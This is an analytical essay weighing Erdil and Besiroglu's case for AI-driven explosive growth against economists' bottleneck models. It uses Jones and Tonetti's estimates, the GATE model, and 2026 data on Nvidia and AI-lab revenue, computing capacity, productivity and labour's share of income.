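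Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* uses a model by Benjamin Jones in which automating a share of the economy can at most divide output by the share that is left. Software makes up about 2 percent of the economy, so automating all of it would add at most about 2 percent to output. If thinking work makes up 30 percent, automating all of it would add at most about 42 percent, or some 3.5 percent a year over a decade. With ρ at −1 and workers free to move into the remaining jobs, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a doubling of output, or about 7 percent a year over the same period. In both calculations, full automation of remote work would not bring explosive growth by itself, which fits Erdil's view that automation has to spread to most of the economy first.

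When Patel raised these objections, Erdil and Besiroglu agreed that bottlenecks exist. But they said that an economist who wants to rule out explosive growth has to say which tasks AI cannot do, how much of the economy those tasks make up, how hard they are to replace, and how many workers would move into them. They asked whether the Baumol effect would make an economy that could double in one year without bottlenecks take two years or five. Besiroglu added that the O-ring model is surprisingly optimistic because it multiplies inputs together, so output can grow without limit even if one input stays fixed.

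Erdil also complained that economists ask how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal can get, which is a question about the level of output, not its growth rate. This only partly answers them, because a limit on the level also limits how long fast growth can last. If output can rise only 100-fold, growth of 30 percent a year can last only 17.5 years.

It was reasonable to ask for numbers in 2025, and economists have since provided them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a weak-link model to American data since 1950. They found that machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed, so most productivity growth came from handing more tasks to machines. If firms had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Computers' share of income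 in the private business sector also fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if cheap computing cannot replace the other things a business needs.

Jones and Tonetti used their model to project growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

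Jones and Tonetti assume stronger bottlenecks than Erdil and Besiroglu do. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another, so a low value means a strong bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, which corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3. Erdil and Besiroglu had written that a ρ below −2 could block a massive rise in output, but that such values were probably outside the plausible range. They relied on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti cite lower estimates, and argue that even these are too high for single tasks because they include the effect of firms automating more.

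The economists seem to have the better evidence on this point, but it matters less than the pace of automation. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a tenth of tasks left, the formula still gives a 27-fold rise. To keep growth at 30 percent, AI has to take over about 12 percent of the remaining tasks every year when ρ is −1, or about 17 percent with Jones and Tonetti's elasticity. Past automation has been far slower than either, at single-digit rates that have often declined, as Windows on Theory notes. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore need AI to automate tasks much faster than in the past, whichever elasticity is right.

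The two sides are closer on dates than their reputations suggest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on Jones's work. Erdil probably wouldn't object, since he didn't expect US growth above 5 percent until about 2060. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario is quicker, with growth at 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will resemble the computer industry or the rest of the economy.

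### Whether they use bottlenecks consistently

Erdil and Besiroglu rely on bottlenecks to argue against a software-only singularity, but play them down when economists cite them against explosive growth. Besiroglu told Patel that he accepts the economists' premise more fully than they do but still rejects their conclusion. Erdil explained that "you need to scale everything at once".

In a software-only singularity, the supply of chips is fixed. If thinking and experiments each make up half of AI research, and the substitution parameter ρ is −1, unlimited thinking would only double the pace of research, because the supply of chips would limit experiments. In a broadly automated economy, AI workers would also build chip factories and power stations, so investment could increase every important input. Explosive growth is therefore possible there even with a value of ρ that would stop a software-only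 singularity.

Their defence works only if investment can increase every input. Erdil and Besiroglu looked for inputs that it could not increase, and found that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use and has nearly a hundred times as much habitable land as they have built on. A hundredfold rise is enough for about 17 years of explosive growth. But slow permits or clinical trials could act as fixed inputs, as chips do, and then their argument against the singularity would also apply to their own forecast of explosive growth. That forecast also depends on robots, because AI that could do only remote work would leave physical labour as the scarce input.

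### What happens when the pieces are combined

All these calculations treat automation as something that arrives from outside. In reality its speed would depend on investment, which would depend on growth. Epoch AI released a model in March 2025 that joins them up, called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). As the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets out, the model works in a loop:

- Investment buys chips and research. Better algorithms make each chip go further, so the model counts both together as "effective compute".
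- Some of this computing power trains AI. Past a certain threshold, every tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them.
- The rest runs "digital workers", who join people on the automated tasks. Tasks, capital and natural resources together produce output, and part of that goes back into investment.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The default ρ is −0.65, which makes the bottleneck milder than in the examples above.

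In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how early growth took off in their model. Growth passed 20 percent when AI could do only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent when AI could do between 50 and 70 percent. They then made the model more conservative by adding uncertain investors, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who never change tasks. Growth still reached 12 percent with 40 percent of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation.

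Growth comes much earlier than in the table because automation is much faster, and this depends on enormous investment. In the default model, the world spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, and its economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that growth figure extremely unlikely and cannot fully explain why real investors spend so much less. Even after a rapid build-out, spending on AI computing was 1.4 percent of US output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Investors may be too timid, as Potlogea and Ho suggest, but it seems at least as likely that they see obstacles the model leaves out.

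In GATE, firms adopt AI without delay and digital workers need no robots. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth, and it cannot produce a software-only singularity. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How Close Are We to AGI*, Erdil said the model was not meant to predict anything. He finds it useful for spotting when people's beliefs about chips, software and investment imply much faster automation than they realise. With its default settings, GATE reaches full automation in perhaps 10 to 15 years, sooner than Erdil expects AI to automate even remote work.

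## What revenue, computing power and productivity say about the pace

Erdil gets his own date from a much simpler calculation than GATE's. He estimates how long AI revenue would take to match the combined wages of everyone who could do their job from home.

### The extrapolation of April 2025

Erdil starts with the United States, where workers receive about 60 percent of output and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages. The wages for these jobs therefore total about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces around a quarter of world output, so the same share everywhere would come to $30 trillion. He lowers this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

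He then asks when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion a year. He chose Nvidia because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. The answer depends on how its growth continues:

- At a constant percentage rate, revenue gets there in seven to eight years.
- At a constant amount, it takes centuries. Since early 2023, Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue times four) every quarter.
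- On the path Erdil prefers, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

Erdil expects a slowdown partly because internet companies went through one. Their worldwide revenue rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, about one doubling a year. Since then it has doubled at most twice, after inflation. He thinks AI can eventually escape such a slowdown, but only after broad automation.

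One industry is weak evidence for a general rule, and the potential market for internet companies never included all the world's wages, as the market for AI might. Still, internet companies were growing as fast as AI companies are now until just before they slowed, so rapid growth today is a poor guide to growth in five years.

### The same calculation with late-2026 revenue

This report repeats Erdil's calculation with newer figures. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, an annual rate of about $463 billion. Reaching $20 trillion a year would take another 5.4 doublings.

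| Growth from October 2026 | Year revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| One doubling a year | 2032 |
| First doubling takes a year, each later one 1.43 times as long | about 2041 |
| The latest quarter's increase, repeated every quarter | about 2089 |

If growth slows continuously instead of in steps, the middle date becomes 2043, so the early 2040s is a fair reading of Erdil's preferred path. The stepwise rule gives about 2051 if it starts from the revenue he could see in April 2025. Less than two years of fast growth has brought the date forward by ten years, because the rule now places the start of the slowdown in the future.

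Nvidia's revenue has clearly grown faster than it would have by a constant amount each quarter. It was $39.3 billion in the last quarter before Erdil wrote, according to the company's accounts, and adding $5 billion a quarter would have taken it to about $74 billion by October 2026. Erdil's slowing path gives roughly $101 billion to $113 billion, depending on how one applies it, and constant percentage growth gives $114 billion to $132 billion. The actual figure is at the bottom of the range for constant percentage growth, so close to the slowing path that it does little to show which of the two revenue is following.

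The growth rate is more informative. Nvidia's year-on-year revenue growth rose from 56 percent in the quarter ending July 2025 to 106 percent in the quarter ending July 2026. On Erdil's preferred path, the growth rate should have fallen by about 40 percent since he wrote. Growth may now be slowing slightly. It was 103 percent in the latest quarter, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a company forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter, which implies growth of about 91 percent.

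### Whether chip sales can stand for automated work

Nvidia's customers buy chips before they know how much they will use them. If they buy too many, Nvidia's revenue rises without any increase in automation and may fall later. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Spending can keep growing after that, but more of the money has to come from lenders, investors or savings.

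Revenue from AI services is a better sign of use. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It also cites estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion for all generative AI. If $200 billion tripled every year, it would reach $20 trillion around the end of 2030. With Erdil's slowdown, it would take until about 2041, the same year as for Nvidia.

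That agreement is partly luck, but it means the early-2040s date depends on the slowdown rather than on the choice to count chips instead of services. You and Bye see some sign of a slowdown, because the two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. The figures are too rough to be sure, and Anthropic counts the full price customers pay through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

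You and Bye suggest that this year's surge came from coding agents becoming widely useful in late 2025. Similarly, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, then threefold in 2024. This fits Besiroglu's idea that AI gains a few large abilities one at a time. A new ability brings a burst of sales, and growth slows as customers finish adopting it, unless another ability arrives first.

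Revenue could therefore come from better AI or from wider use of existing AI. You and Bye expect that it would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. Fast revenue growth is good evidence that many customers adopt useful AI quickly, but weaker evidence that AI will soon gain the abilities it still lacks, since scores on the Remote Labor Index were still low while sales were rising quickly.

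The $20 trillion threshold may be too high, because AI may cost much less than the worker it replaces. If AI did a $60,000 job for $6,000, remote work could be fully automated while AI revenue was still far below today's wages. Customers might also spend trillions on AI for things they would never have paid a person to do, in which case revenue would reach the threshold too early. The projected date also depends on the threshold chosen. At $10 trillion, the slowing path for Nvidia ends in about 2036.

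Besiroglu set a lower threshold for changing his mind. He told Patel in 2025 that he would "certainly update quite a lot" if OpenAI's revenue reached about $500 billion, but not much at $100 billion. He thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance of its reaching $100 billion. Erdil added that people spend trillions of dollars on oil without it transforming the economy. You and Bye put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026, three times as much as a year before. If it kept tripling each year, it would pass $100 billion in mid-2027 and $500 billion around the end of 2028.

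Besiroglu named no date for either figure, and he spoke when OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so his test would now make more sense if applied to whichever company is largest. Even $500 billion is only 2.5 percent of Erdil's $20 trillion, so Besiroglu would change his mind long before AI took over most remote work, which makes his test a useful early warning.

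### How much computing power remote work would need

Erdil also estimates the date from the supply of chips. He points out that reasoning models and agents already produce long runs of text for each answer or action. Because of Moravec's paradox, he thinks AI will at first be no more efficient than a person on the last tasks it learns.

AI would need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. Erdil assumes that one brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. If chips keep improving at their present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations a second in 20 years, ten times the total for all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, or 1/2,500 of that total.

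The comparison with all human brains favors a late date, because remote workers are a minority of the world's people and work only part of the day. Replacing just the hours they work might take a tenth of the computing power or less. But a brain may do far more operations than Erdil assumes.

The stock of chips has grown quickly since Erdil wrote. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. One H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Epoch AI calculates in *AI Chip Sales* from each chip's specified speed. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second by Erdil's measure, and the total sold comes to about one H100 equivalent for every 400 people in the world.

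Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at about sixfold. If the total stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold every year from the end of 2025, it would match all human brains combined in about 2032 and reach Erdil's 10²⁶ in about 2035.

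But 10 billion H100 equivalents would cost tens of trillions of dollars, even if chip prices kept halving every two and a half years. The world could hardly afford that by 2032 without faster economic growth, much cheaper chips or both. Erdil and Besiroglu have this constraint in mind when they say AI progress needs a growing economy.

Better software could make the constraint much less important. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

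This finding is compatible with Erdil's view of new tasks, because it tracks the price of an ability after AI has acquired it, while he is talking about the price when AI first acquires it. A new model can cost more per task than the last one even while last year's abilities become almost free. Use has grown much faster than the supply of chips. *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges* (Jing, 2026) reports that Google's monthly output rose 330-fold in two years, from about 9.7 trillion tokens to more than 3.2 quadrillion. Some of that growth comes from models using more tokens for each task, as Erdil expected.

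The cost decline does weaken Erdil's case about what happens once an AI can do a job. Suppose an AI can do some job in 2030, but only at the same cost as a person. If the cost then fell 13-fold in a year, the shortage of chips would delay wide use of that AI by a year or two, not by a decade. Erdil's case depends on costs falling much more slowly for long, messy work than for test questions. He has not shown this, though it may be true because a test question gives developers a fixed task to make cheaper.

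Measurements of agents offer some support to both sides. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as computing power, so counting operations understates progress. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. At recent growth rates, companies would have sold about 125 million H100 equivalents by then. That is very roughly one frontier agent per H100 equivalent, close to Erdil's assumption of one brain per chip. With efficient open models, however, the same memory could run billions of agents.

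### Revenue per chip

Erdil argues that if AI were already far more productive than people, each chip should earn far more than a person does. In 2025 he estimated that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for every H100 equivalent, close to world output per person. The figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, although the models had become much better. He expected no dramatic rise until AI had automated the economy, and said a fall would not surprise him.

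That still looks right for the whole industry. If the stock of chips grew at its recent rate in the first half of 2026, generative AI revenue of $175 billion in June came to about $6,000 per H100 equivalent sold. This is not strictly comparable with Erdil's figure. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing power goes to things other than frontier AI, so $6,000 is less than chips earn when they run the leading models. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and a revenue rate of about $21 billion, or about $12,000 per H100 equivalent.

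Anthropic is an exception. Its revenue rate rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026. Its spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that pace would have little more than doubled over the same period. Revenue per dollar of computing therefore roughly tripled, even if Anthropic's accounting overstates the level. Erdil saw no reason to expect this sort of rise, though one company's good year does not establish an industry trend.

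A constant revenue per chip would also be weaker evidence about AI's productivity than Erdil supposes. An H100 costs about $30,000 and lasts several years, so owning and running one costs roughly $10,000 a year. Companies competing to sell AI push prices down towards that cost, however valuable the work is to the customer, so a chip could do $100,000 worth of work a year and still earn $10,000.

### Adoption, productivity and labour's share

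Some people have taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that spending on OpenAI's agents for enterprises overtook spending on ChatGPT in April.

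AI can spread easily in fields like mathematics, where a person can start using a useful model the day it comes out, without asking anyone to reorganise a department. Counts of firms that use AI don't show how deeply they use it, because a firm with one trial subscription counts the same as one that has rebuilt its accounts department around agents. Spending is a better guide to this, though it doesn't separate useful work from experiments that managers later abandon.

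The effects of AI are hard to find in national statistics. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the 1.9 percent average from 1988 to 2022.

Slow diffusion would explain normal productivity growth in 2026, and so would AI that is still too unreliable to change most jobs. Firms may also be spending time learning to use AI, which lowers measured productivity before it raises it. Bottlenecks can delay faster growth until late in the process, even when automation is going well. The simplest explanation is that AI is still small relative to the economy. If customers got $600 billion of value from the $200 billion a year they spend on it, that would be about half a percent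 of world output, built up over several years. Nearly everyone in this debate should therefore have expected normal productivity growth in 2026, including people who think AI will transform the economy by 2030.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). That is not far below Erdil's 5 percent threshold, but he forecast growth for a couple of years in a row, and this was one quarter. The government had revised the figure upward partly because of business investment driven by the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later uses its chips to automate a job.

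A fall in labour's share of income would be the most direct sign of machines replacing people. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US income in the third quarter, according to the International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026). The share is on track to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

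AI could have contributed to the fall in labour's share of income by replacing workers, by weakening their position when they negotiate pay, or simply by making chip companies very profitable. Nvidia's profit is running at about $260 billion a year, a little under 1 percent of US income, and the company employs relatively few people. High profits in other industries would also lower labour's share. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether labour's share is falling fastest in the firms and occupations that use AI most. Erdil wrote in 2025 that extrapolating labour's share would put full automation a century or more away, but he gave that trend little weight because he expects the change to come late and fast.
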